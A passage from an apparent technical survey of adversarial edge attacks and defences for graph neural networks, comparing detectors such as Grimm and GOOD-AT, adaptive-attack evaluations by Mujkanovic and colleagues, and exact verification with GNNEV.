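A defender who knew the type of attack could do better by choosing one component. For direct attacks on targets with more than ten neighbours, the outlier test alone had an AUC above 0.91 on all three datasets. But for single edges added to poorly connected nodes on Citeseer, its AUC was 0.09, so on average it ranked the adversarial edge as less suspicious than 91% of the genuine ones. Averaging the scores avoids the worst of these failures but doesn't match the best results.

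Xu and colleagues let the defender choose the threshold and either delete the highest-scoring edges or send them for inspection, so they don't report how many genuine edges would be wrongly removed. They did test how EDoG scores random edges added without any attack, which are a rough stand-in for unusual genuine edges. Ideally, EDoG would rank a random edge as more suspicious than an ordinary one half the time. In most tests on Cora and Citeseer it did so more often than that, but in nearly every test it did so less often than the Katz index.

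### Finding attacked nodes first

A defender can also start by looking for the attacked nodes. Zhang, Regol and colleagues (2021), in *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs*, propose a threshold test for single nodes under targeted attack. To decide whether someone has tampered with a group of nodes, they use a kernel two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. They apply their method to a network of Bitcoin transactions.

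Detecting a victim narrows the search a great deal but, like RGCN's variances, doesn't show which of the victim's edges are adversarial.

Feng, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* that message passing makes the two ends of an adversarial edge more alike, so these edges are hard to detect by comparing representations learned on the attacked graph. On Cora after a PGD attack, the similarities of adversarial and genuine edges had almost the same distribution. The paper's method turns node scores into edge scores, then tries to restore genuine edges that were wrongly removed.

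Their method instead trains a model to recognise whether a node belongs with a sample of its surroundings. A node that doesn't match its own neighbourhood gets a high anomaly score, and an edge's score is the sum of its two nodes' scores. The method deletes the highest-scoring edges, and Feng and colleagues call the result a rough graph. As with UAG's weights, a victim's high score counts against all of its edges, so the method may delete genuine edges along with adversarial ones.

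Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this step discards many true edges, so they try to restore them. They train an encoder $f$ on the rough graph $G$, add a random selection of the deleted edges to form $G'$, and keep the addition if

$$I(G, f(G)) - I(G', f(G')) < \alpha$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between a graph and its representation. A large drop suggests that the returned edges don't fit the patterns that the encoder has learned. A few adversarial edges could still return in a selection that is mostly genuine.

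The threshold $\alpha$ is 0.0005 on every dataset, which suits a deployed defender better than tuning it to each attack. But Feng and colleagues chose that value after comparing classification accuracy under a 5% PGD attack, so the choice used labels. Some competing methods had a greater advantage, since four deleted exactly as many edges as the attacker had changed and Jaccard-GCN used the best of five thresholds.

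The method was more accurate than all nine competitors under PGD attacks. On Cora, its accuracy was 77.3% at a 5% attack budget and 59.2% at 40%, about two points above the best competitor each time. Feng and colleagues do not report how many genuine edges the method deleted, or how many of those it restored.

### Grimm: watching the model learn

Liu and colleagues' defence, Grimm, looks for attacked nodes while the GNN trains. After each pass through the training data, it records every node's representation in one layer. The sequence of these records is the node's feature trajectory. Liu and colleagues found that the trajectories of nodes misclassified because of a Metattack looked different from those of other nodes.

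In place of the perturbed set, Grimm needs a part of the graph that the defender knows to be clean. In the experiments this was a random tenth of each graph. Grimm uses it as follows:

1. Generate many trajectories that the GNN could plausibly produce.
2. Discard those whose mean squared distance from a trajectory in the clean part is below a threshold $\rho$. The rest serve as detectors of abnormal behaviour.
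3. Flag a node if its trajectory's average distance from the detectors is at most $\rho$.
4. Compute a separate trajectory for each edge of a flagged node, and delete the edges whose trajectories are abnormal.
5. If none of the edges is abnormal, assume that the attacker deleted one, and try adding edges to the node until one fits.
6. Return the GNN's parameters to their values from a few passes earlier and continue training.

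Step 5 makes Grimm one of the few defences that can restore deleted edges. Under a 20% Metattack, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 59.0% to 73.5% on Cora, only slightly above Jaccard-GCN's 73.2%, and from 62.7% to 70.8% on Citeseer. The gain was largest on Polblogs, which has no features to compare, where accuracy rose from 52.3% to 82.1%. On Pubmed, however, Grimm's 75.1% was below four other defences. If the defender has no trusted part of the graph, Grimm can learn normal trajectories from a trusted outside graph, but this lowered the GCN's accuracy by 1.7 to 5.6 points.

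In the extended version of *Grimm* (2024), Liu and colleagues prove that the trajectories of attacked nodes are distinguishable from those of other nodes. The proof treats the distances between trajectories as normally distributed and shows that attacked nodes have a different distribution. The two distributions can still overlap. If their means are one standard deviation apart, for example, the best threshold misclassifies 31% of each group.

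The choice of $\rho$ therefore matters. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy is stable over a wide range, but the ranges they plot run from 0.5 to 5 on Cora and from 0.1 to 1 on Citeseer, so a defender with a new graph wouldn't know which scale to use. The defender could set $\rho$ without attack labels by holding back some of the trusted part's trajectories and choosing the $\rho$ that flags, say, 1% of them. This would control the false-positive rate if the trusted part resembles the rest of the graph, but it wouldn't measure recall.

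The extended version also shows one run on Cora in which the number of adversarial edges falls during training, with only a few unnecessary edges added. Liu and colleagues do not report how many genuine edges Grimm deletes across their experiments.

### Diffusion models

*Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) presents DiffSP, which adds noise to an attacked graph to hide the adversarial changes, then removes the noise and the changes together. The paper describes DiffSP as prior-free because it assumes neither homophily nor a particular attack, and tests it on nine datasets against nine evasion attacks. DiffSP does not need to be told which edges were perturbed, but it does need clean training data to learn what clean graphs look like.

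The diffusion model from He and colleagues also needs a clean graph, although their main tests use poisoning attacks. They used a model trained on a different graph only for Pubmed.

He et al. compared both methods under five Nettack changes per target. On Cora, where the GCN scored 57.6%, DiffSP reached 74.5% and their own method 78.7%. But their method needs a list of the attacked nodes to reach 78.7%, and its general mode reached only 62.1%, slightly below Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN. On Citeseer, the general mode reached 79.1%, compared with 57.4% for SVD-GCN. A test for attacked nodes, like that of Zhang, Regol and colleagues, could in principle supply the list, but its mistakes would carry over into the repair.

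False removals seem modest in these tests. On unattacked graphs, the general mode was 0.7 points less accurate than a GCN on Cora, 1.1 on Citeseer and 2.3 on Pubmed. Much of this accuracy depends on the rule against adding edges that the attacked graph lacks. Without it, accuracy on Cora was 32.5% at every attack rate, so the model had learned how edges are distributed among nodes but not which papers cite each other.

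The method's last step, the feature filter, ranks the remaining edges by how much their two nodes' features differ. It deletes the edges with the largest differences if either node has few neighbours. The defender must choose both cut-offs, and the limit on neighbours varies by dataset.

### Pruning edges from a clean graph

Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, gives an unusually direct measure of the harm done by removing clean edges. Wang trains a GCN and builds a second graph by linking each node to those with the most similar representations. Wang then scores each original edge using a spectral comparison of the two graphs. An edge scores high if it joins two nodes that are close in the original graph but far apart in the second one. Wang deletes the 20% of edges with the highest scores, so the method needs neither a score threshold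 nor an estimate of the number of adversarial edges.

Wang applied this pruning to the clean Citeseer graph, which has no adversarial edges. It deleted about 900 genuine edges and reduced accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%. Wang then added the same adversarial edges to the original and pruned graphs without retraining either model or pruning again, so the method could not delete any of them.

With 5% and 10% added edges, the unpruned model was still more accurate, by 1.3 and 1.1 points. At the attack's maximum of 678 edges, the pruned model scored 66.3% and the unpruned one 66.2%. Wang concludes that pruning substantially improves robustness. The pruned model's accuracy barely changed under attack, but pruning had already lowered it by 2.2 points, as much as the strongest attack lowered the unpruned model's accuracy.

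## How much do these estimates lose when the attacker knows the defence?

Most results so far come from transfer attacks, in which the attacker chooses adversarial edges to fool an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how much worse defences do when the attacker designs the attack against the specific defence. Their attacker knows the model, its parameters, the data and every detail of the defence.

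They sorted 49 published defences into groups, according to whether a method improves the graph, the training or the architecture. From most groups they picked one defence, usually the most cited, and they made their choices before running any experiments. This gave them seven. Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and RGCN all estimate which edges or neighbours to trust. The other two don't try to tell adversarial edges from genuine ones:

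- GRAND trains on several random copies of the data, each with some nodes' features set to zero, and penalises the model if its predictions differ between copies.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average of the neighbours' messages with a soft version of the median. If four messages are +1 and one is -10, the average is -1.2 but the median is still +1.

The experiments used Citeseer and a version of Cora with 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, each with five random splits into training, validation and test nodes. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Targeted attacks were aimed at 120 papers with 1 to 25 neighbours, and could make up to twice as many changes as the target had neighbours.

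Many of the defences did poorly with their designers' settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned them to be more robust without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They also tuned the undefended GCN, since a badly tuned baseline is easy to beat.

### One score for all budgets

A defence can look good at one budget and bad at another. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore ran several attacks at each budget, kept the most damaging result, and joined these results into a curve $c(b)$ of accuracy against budget. They compared this curve with the accuracy $a$ of a neural network that ignores the edges, which no change to the edges can affect:

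$$\text{score} \propto \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a\big)\, db$$

The integral stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the curve falls to $a$. Beyond that budget, the defender would do better to discard the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues scale the area to give the 0-to-1 score used earlier in the GOOD-AT results.

Suppose the network without edges classifies 60% of papers correctly, and a defended GNN's accuracy falls linearly from 84% without an attack to 60% at a budget of 7.5%. The area above the 60% baseline is a triangle, with area $\frac{1}{2} \times 24 \times 7.5 = 90$. Perfect accuracy up to a 15% budget would give $40 \times 15 = 600$, so the score is $90/600 = 0.15$.

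A defence that loses too much accuracy on the clean graph also scores lower, because its curve starts lower. For targeted attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues used the whole area under the curve, since their attacks succeeded against almost every target within the largest budget.

### What was left of the robustness

Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with transfer attacks. This is a relative drop in the scores (from 0.30 to 0.18, for example), not a 40-point drop in accuracy. The difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases, even though the global transfer attacks were probably already stronger than those in most papers.

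Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN under global attacks, and most of the others did about the same. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported. On Cora, a global attack that changed 2% of the edges, about 100 of them, reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. In one of the main comparisons its accuracy fell to 9%, which is lower than the 14% or so expected from guessing at random among the seven topics.

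Li and colleagues, who designed GOOD-AT, later ran the seven defences on the attacked graphs from this study. The table gives the scores for global attacks on Cora. The "transfer" columns show scores against an attack designed for the GCN, and the "adaptive" columns show scores against one designed for the defence in that row. A GCN that lost no accuracy would score 0.61.

| Defence | Poisoning, transfer | Poisoning, adaptive | Evasion, transfer | Evasion, adaptive |
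|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (undefended) | – | 0.15 | – | 0.34 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.17 | 0.12 | – | – |
| GNNGuard | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| RGCN | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| GRAND | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

SVD-GCN raises the average drop considerably. Across the seven defences, the mean drop from transfer to adaptive attacks is 37% for poisoning and 24% for evasion, but without SVD-GCN it is 29% and 10%. "40% too optimistic" is therefore a poor guide to any single defence. Even defences with modest drops can have little or no advantage over the GCN. Under adaptive poisoning, Pro-GNN, RGCN and SVD-GCN all score below the GCN, and GNNGuard scores only 0.04 above it.

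GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, the two methods that don't judge edges, lost the smallest share of their scores in both settings. Two methods are too few to establish a rule, and results also depended on the dataset. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found no sign that a defence must lose accuracy on the clean graph to become robust. The models that were most accurate on clean graphs also tended to resist attacks best. A defender who accepts many false removals in the hope of better security may therefore gain no robustness from them.

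Both graphs are small because most of the defences don't scale. In one run on OGBN-Arxiv, a graph of about 170,000 papers, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a filter that deletes edges between papers with low cosine similarity. The filter helped against a transfer attack, but under an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than a GCN.

### Why a known filter fails

An attacker who knows which edges a filter deletes can avoid adding them. In the previous section's Jaccard example, with 20 words per paper and a threshold of 0.05, the filter deletes an edge to a paper that shares only one word with the target. If the papers share two words, their similarity is 2/38, or 0.053, and the filter keeps the edge. If papers drew their words at random from Cora's vocabulary, about 3% of them would share at least two with the target. The attacker needs five papers on other topics and would have around 70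 to choose from.

The defender could raise the threshold, but this would also delete more genuine citations across the whole graph. The attacker only has to find a few edges above the threshold.

The adaptive attacks on Jaccard-GCN linked papers that had at least some words in common. These edges joined papers of different classes as often as the edges in attacks on a plain GCN did, so the filter limited which edges the attacker could add but did not keep out links between classes.

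GNNGuard was harder to get past. The original GNNGuard code deletes edges between nodes with a cosine similarity below 0.1 and switches off the learned pruning that the paper describes. The adaptive attacks linked nodes with very similar features, and they joined nodes of the same class more often than attacks on a GCN did. This suggests that GNNGuard blocks some of the most harmful edges.

The attacker can also delete genuine edges, which leaves nothing for a filter to inspect. In the nine-neighbour example, deleting two genuine edges and adding three adversarial ones takes five changes, as many as the original attack, and the average becomes

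$$\frac{2 - 3}{5} = -0.20$$

which is further below zero than the original attack's -0.11. The attacker now needs only three edges that pass the filter instead of five. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that most changes in the strongest attacks were still additions, but that attacks on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC relied on deletions more than the others did. Deletions also mattered more in targeted attacks than in global ones.

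SVD-GCN needed a different approach because it doesn't judge edges by their features. It keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, so the attacker has to estimate how much of each new edge would survive. If $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the $r$ strongest eigenvectors of the clean graph's adjacency matrix, Mujkanovic and colleagues compute

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}$$

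and treat $W_{ij}$ as the share of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ that the defence keeps. Two well-connected papers with $P_{ii} = 0.9$ and $P_{jj} = 0.7$ give 0.8, so most of the edge's weight survives. Two obscure papers with values of 0.05 give 0.05, and the edge almost disappears. An attack that uses these weights links papers with many neighbours, and SVD-GCN has no protection against such edges.

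These edges change the strongest patterns in the graph, which earlier researchers thought a defender would notice. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that it's unclear how a defender could notice this without having the clean graph or knowing what its patterns normally look like. They also found that effective attacks on a plain GCN can change these patterns, which undermines the observation that inspired SVD-GCN.

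### A failed attack can look like a good defence

The first version of the attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work, and the one on SVD-GCN about three days. Pro-GNN required a series of workarounds. At first, the edges Mujkanovic and colleagues found did damage only if the defender trained the model from the same random starting point as the attacker. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that Pro-GNN was robust. The team solved the problem by training several copies of the model from different starting points and choosing one at random for each step of the attack.

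Filters can cause a similar problem. PGD and related attacks calculate how a small change to each possible edge would affect the model's errors. If a filter removes an edge completely, this calculation gives zero, even if the edge would become useful under slightly different conditions. The attacker can avoid this by switching off or softening the filter during the search, then testing the resulting graph on the complete defence.

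The attacker's objective also matters. An attack that maximises the usual classification loss can use its budget on papers the model already misclassifies, because making a wrong prediction more confident also raises the loss. Mujkanovic and colleagues used objectives that do not reward this.

Two of the seven defences had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers. The designers' attack on SVD-GCN showed that it was vulnerable but did much less damage than the one from Mujkanovic and colleagues, even though the designers broke the usual rules by giving edges fractional weights. Soft-Median-GDC's designers had attacked it directly with gradient-based methods, and outside attackers still lowered its measured robustness. Designers may lack the time or incentive to break their own method, so their results are best read as a first attempt.

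### Does the attacker need to know everything?

The adaptive figures assume that the attacker knows the platform's exact model and data. Few real attackers do, so a deployed defence might do better than these figures suggest. But an attack can still be quite effective with much less information.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the poisoning attack designed for GNNGuard reduced Jaccard-GCN's score to 0.13, while the attack designed for Jaccard-GCN itself reduced it only to 0.23. Both defences rely on feature similarity, so edges that pass one often pass the other. An attacker who knows only that a platform treats links between dissimilar accounts as suspicious could therefore do a lot of damage.

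Some attacks work well even against defences they weren't designed for. The poisoning attack designed for Pro-GNN reduced GNNGuard to 0.18 and GRAND to 0.20, slightly lower than the attacks designed for those two defences did. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend testing new defences on at least their collection of attacked graphs, especially those made for Pro-GNN. Failure on any of these graphs is enough to show that a defence isn't robust, so no new attack is needed in that case.

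Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection hadn't included the graphs made to attack it. In Li and colleagues' poisoning tests, it scored at least 0.20 against every attack except the one designed for it, better than the GCN did against most of them.

### GOOD-AT under attack from its designers

GOOD-AT did well on the Cora evasion graphs in this collection, but the attackers had designed all of those graphs for other models. Li and colleagues therefore also used two versions of PGD to test GOOD-AT against attackers who can consult its detectors.

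The resampling attack runs PGD as usual until the last step, when it draws the actual edges to change. If a detector flags an edge, the attack discards it and draws another, and it continues until it has used up its budget. The penalty attack instead adds the detectors' average score to PGD's objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2 K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i,j} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, f_k(e_{ij})$$

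Here $f_k(e_{ij})$ is detector $k$'s score for the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, $N$ is the number of nodes, $K$ is the number of detectors and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attack minimises $\mathcal{L}$, so it avoids edges that the detectors rate as suspicious.

The next table gives accuracy on Cora in percent:

| Budget (% of edges) | GCN, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, penalty | GOOD-AT, resampling |
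|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.3 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| 6 | 75.1 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| 9 | 72.2 | 82.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| 12 | 67.8 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 77.5 |
| 15 | 66.4 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 76.5 |

Resampling did the most damage at every budget. At the 15% budget, it lowered GOOD-AT's accuracy by 5.1 points more than ordinary PGD did, or about 100 more misclassified papers in a test set of nearly 2,000. GOOD-AT was still ten points more accurate than the GCN under ordinary PGD.

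However, in Li and colleagues' other set of results, ordinary PGD at this budget reduced GOOD-AT's accuracy to 76.8%. The unexplained gap between the two sets is therefore almost as large as the measured effect of the adaptive attack.

The attacks are also weaker than they could be. The resampling attack searches for harmful edges without using the detectors, and applies them only when it draws the final graph. Many of its best edges are then rejected, and their replacements come from a search that wasn't designed to find harmful edges the detectors would miss. A stronger attack would exclude the flagged edges early and search again among the rest.

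The penalty attack uses the detectors during the search, but it penalises their average score, while GOOD-AT deletes an edge if any one detector flags it. Suppose one of 20 detectors gives an edge a score of 0.95 and the other 19 give it 0.05. The average is only 0.095, so the penalty is small even though GOOD-AT will delete the edge. Penalising the highest score would match the defence better. This mismatch could explain why the penalty attack did less damage than resampling.

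Neither attack tries to make the detectors flag genuine edges. GOOD-AT describes each edge partly by the GCN's representations of its two nodes, which change when the attacker adds edges nearby. An attacker could look for additions that pass the detectors but make them flag the target's genuine citations, which the defence would then delete. Whether this would work is an open question, but it's an obvious thing for an independent tester to try.

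Li and colleagues' other defence, self-training, cuts the edges between training and test nodes. They say that attackers can easily get around the cut by spreading changes across the whole graph. To estimate the cost to the attacker, they spread Metattack's changes evenly and measured the accuracy of an undefended GCN:

| Budget (% of edges) | Usual Metattack | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.4 | 79.2 |
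| 10 | 71.6 | 75.6 |
| 15 | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| 20 | 60.3 | 66.8 |

The evenly spread attack is weaker but still serious. Jin and colleagues measured 83.1% accuracy for a GCN on unattacked Cora. At a 20% budget, the usual attack lowers this by 22.8 points and the evenly spread attack by 16.3, about 70% as much. These figures are for a GCN without the defence, so they don't show how accurate self-training remains under an attack designed to avoid the cut.

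### Do edges that escape detection do less damage?

From these experiments, Li and colleagues hypothesise, but don't prove, that the more an adversarial edge differs from genuine ones, the more damage it does and the easier it is to detect. Attackers would then face a trade-off, because to escape a good detector they would have to choose edges that look more genuine and harm the model less.

The idea is plausible because the most harmful edges bring in messages from another class, and those messages often make the edges stand out. The resampling experiment also supports it. No detector flagged the final edges, so GOOD-AT worked like an ordinary GCN on that graph. The 76.5% is therefore roughly what an undefended GCN would have scored, compared with 66.4% when the attacker could choose freely.

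Undetected edges do less damage than an unrestricted attack, but the damage can still be substantial. In Li and colleagues' other tests, GOOD-AT's accuracy without an attack was about 85%. If that also holds here, the unrestricted attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by about 19 points and the undetected edges lowered accuracy by about 9, nearly half as much. The true share is probably higher, because the resampling attack used its available options poorly.

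The transfer results give a rough check of how much an attacker gives up to get past other defences. They show how an undefended GCN scores against edges designed to beat something else. The last column compares the drop from 0.61, the GCN's score without any damage, with the drop caused by the attack designed against the GCN itself.

| Setting | Attack designed for | GCN's score | Damage kept (%) |
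|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | GCN | 0.15 | 100 |
| Poisoning | Jaccard-GCN | 0.17 | 96 |
| Poisoning | GNNGuard | 0.20 | 89 |
| Evasion | GCN | 0.34 | 100 |
| Evasion | Jaccard-GCN | 0.36 | 93 |
| Evasion | GNNGuard | 0.46 | 56 |

An attacker gives up very little to get past Jaccard-GCN. Getting past GNNGuard means giving up a noticeable amount in evasion attacks but only a little in poisoning attacks. A defender therefore can't count on the attacker having to give up much.

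Li and colleagues accept that attacks on other defences transfer well. Their hypothesis is about an ideal detector that uses every difference between adversarial and genuine edges, whereas Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard check only one. The hypothesis is hard to test because a successful attack would show only that the detector wasn't ideal. GOOD-AT's detectors learned from PGD attacks on a single graph, and an attacker can look for kinds of harmful edges that PGD rarely produces.

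The attack on SVD-GCN also shows that harm to an undefended GCN can be a misleading measure of an attack's strength. The attack did almost no damage to the GCN, which scored 0.55 under poisoning and 0.58 under evasion, but it reduced SVD-GCN's scores to 0.03 and 0.02. Edges that barely affect one model can ruin another because a defence has weaknesses that the plain GCN lacks.

Average accuracy matters less to an attacker with one target. A fraudster who wants to protect a single account needs only a few edges that pass the detectors and outweigh that account's genuine neighbours. Such edges could be enough even if they are rare and barely lower average accuracy.

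### Newer defences, older attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues classified 49 defences and attacked seven of them. PA-GNN, which learns from attacks simulated on other graphs, and UAG, which gives less weight to uncertain nodes, were classified but not attacked, so the 40% figure doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover GOOD-AT, LLM4RGNN or the graph prompts, which came later.

PA-GNN's attention scores for genuine and adversarial edges differ only slightly on average, which suggests a starting point for an adaptive attack. An attacker with a copy of the model could calculate the score of every possible edge and add the edges with the highest scores.

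An attacker could take the same approach to LLM4RGNN, targeting a language model's relevance ratings instead of attention scores. LLM4RGNN missed some adversarial edges even under an ordinary Metattack, which wasn't designed to deceive it. An attacker who could run the scoring model would look for more edges that it misses, such as links to papers on a different topic that use similar vocabulary.

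Researchers have started to use the collection of attacked graphs as a standard test. Song and colleagues ran GPromptShield on graphs from the collection that target SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. With only five labelled nodes per class and a model pre-trained with GraphMAE, the prompts with filters reached 45.6% to 57.3% accuracy across the eight tests on Cora and Citeseer. Their simpler strategy without filters reached 63.2% to 66.2%, and GPPT, an older prompt method, reached 20.3% to 46.9%.

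Song and colleagues describe these results as robustness under adaptive attacks, but for GPromptShield the attacks are transfer attacks, because the attackers designed the graphs to defeat four other defences and knew nothing about the prompts. The graphs made for SVD-GCN are an especially easy test because they do little harm to an ordinary GCN. The Citeseer results also suggest that the test was easy, since the simpler strategy scored 59.7% on the clean graph and at least 63% on every attacked one. Attacks that appear to raise accuracy are weak evidence of how a defence would perform under a strong attack.

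The graphs made for GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN are more informative, since GPromptShield also uses feature similarity to decide which nodes need help. But an attacker who knew about GPromptShield could go further by keeping each target's average similarity to its neighbours above the threshold and avoiding edges that the detector flags. The detector comes from GOOD-AT, so an improved attack on GOOD-AT would be a good starting point for attacking GPromptShield.

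The simpler strategy may work well for the same reason as GOOD-AT's self-training. If the extra labels come from a network that uses only features, changes to the edges can't corrupt them. But the attacker can still mislead the GNN that makes the final predictions, and an attacker who can change features could also corrupt the labels.

### What attacks can't show

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If an attack leaves 70 of 100 papers correctly classified, the model's worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 70%, and a better attack might leave only 50 correct. Every score in this section, including the highest, is an upper bound of this kind.

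This makes close comparisons unreliable. Several groups have spent years attacking the GCN, so its measured robustness is probably close to its true robustness. Far fewer people have tried to break each defence, so, as Mujkanovic and colleagues note, the defences' scores are likely to overstate robustness more than the GCN's does. A lead of 0.04, like GNNGuard's for poisoning, could disappear if researchers put a little more effort into attacking the defence.

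Certificates give a lower bound on how many predictions stay correct under attack. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction. If 40 of the same 100 papers have predictions that are both correct and certified, the number that survive the worst attack within that budget is between 40 and 70.

Many certificates come from approximate methods, which replace the model's exact calculations with ones that are easier to analyse. These methods never certify a prediction that an attacker could change, but they may fail to certify a safe one. Other certificates, based on randomised smoothing, hold only with high probability. When exact methods finish running, they give a definite answer for every node.

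*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents an exact method called GNNEV. It uses a set of constraints to describe the possible changes to the graph, the calculations in each layer and the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. A solver then looks for a graph that satisfies all of them. Any such graph is a successful attack, and the prediction is safe if the solver proves that none exists.

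GNNEV needs to know which edges the attacker could change, and takes a set $F$ of "fragile" edges as input. With $E$ as the current edges and $\tilde{E}$ as those after an attack, it considers every graph for which

$$E \setminus F \subseteq \tilde{E} \subseteq E \cup F, \qquad |E \setminus \tilde{E}| + |\tilde{E} \setminus E| \le \Delta$$

The attacker can delete existing edges in $F$ and add missing edges in $F$, up to $\Delta$ changes in total. GNNEV also accepts a separate limit for each node and a range within which the attacker may change each feature.

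The set $F$ contains edges that an attacker might change, whereas the perturbed set contains those that one did change. The defender still has to choose $F$, and the certificate covers no changes outside it. If $F$ contains only the existing edges, the certificate covers deletions but not adversarial edges that an attacker might add later.

Allowing for every possible edge addition takes a lot of computation. In a graph of 2,485 papers, there are about 785 trillion ways to add exactly five edges to a paper that has no neighbours. If the defender can narrow the possible additions down to 50, about 2.1 million combinations remain. A solver doesn't check these one by one, but its work still grows with $F$. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend edge additions only when $F$ is of moderate size. SCIP-MPNN, an earlier exact verifier, supports only deletions. To choose a smaller $F$, the defender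 has to guess which edges an attacker would change, which is a form of the problem that detectors face.

A certificate for edge deletions can show that an attack that may already have happened didn't change a node's predicted class, even if the defender can't identify the adversarial edges. Suppose the model was trained on a clean graph and an attacker then added at most $\Delta$ edges. Deleting those edges from the current graph would recover the clean graph. So if no deletion of up to $\Delta$ existing edges can change the model's prediction for a node, the model must have made the same prediction on the clean graph.

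In the nine-neighbour example, the prediction would correctly fail the test and get no certificate, because deleting two of the adversarial edges changes it. If all nine neighbours pointed to the same topic, the prediction would pass, because deleting any five of them wouldn't change it. Many ordinary papers with mixed neighbours would also fail, so a failed test doesn't show that an attack took place. The defender also has to guess $\Delta$, and a certificate for three changes doesn't cover an attack that made four.

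This reasoning works only for evasion attacks. GNNEV analyses a model with fixed parameters and doesn't consider how they were learned. If the model was trained on a poisoned graph, a certificate can prove that a wrong prediction is stable.
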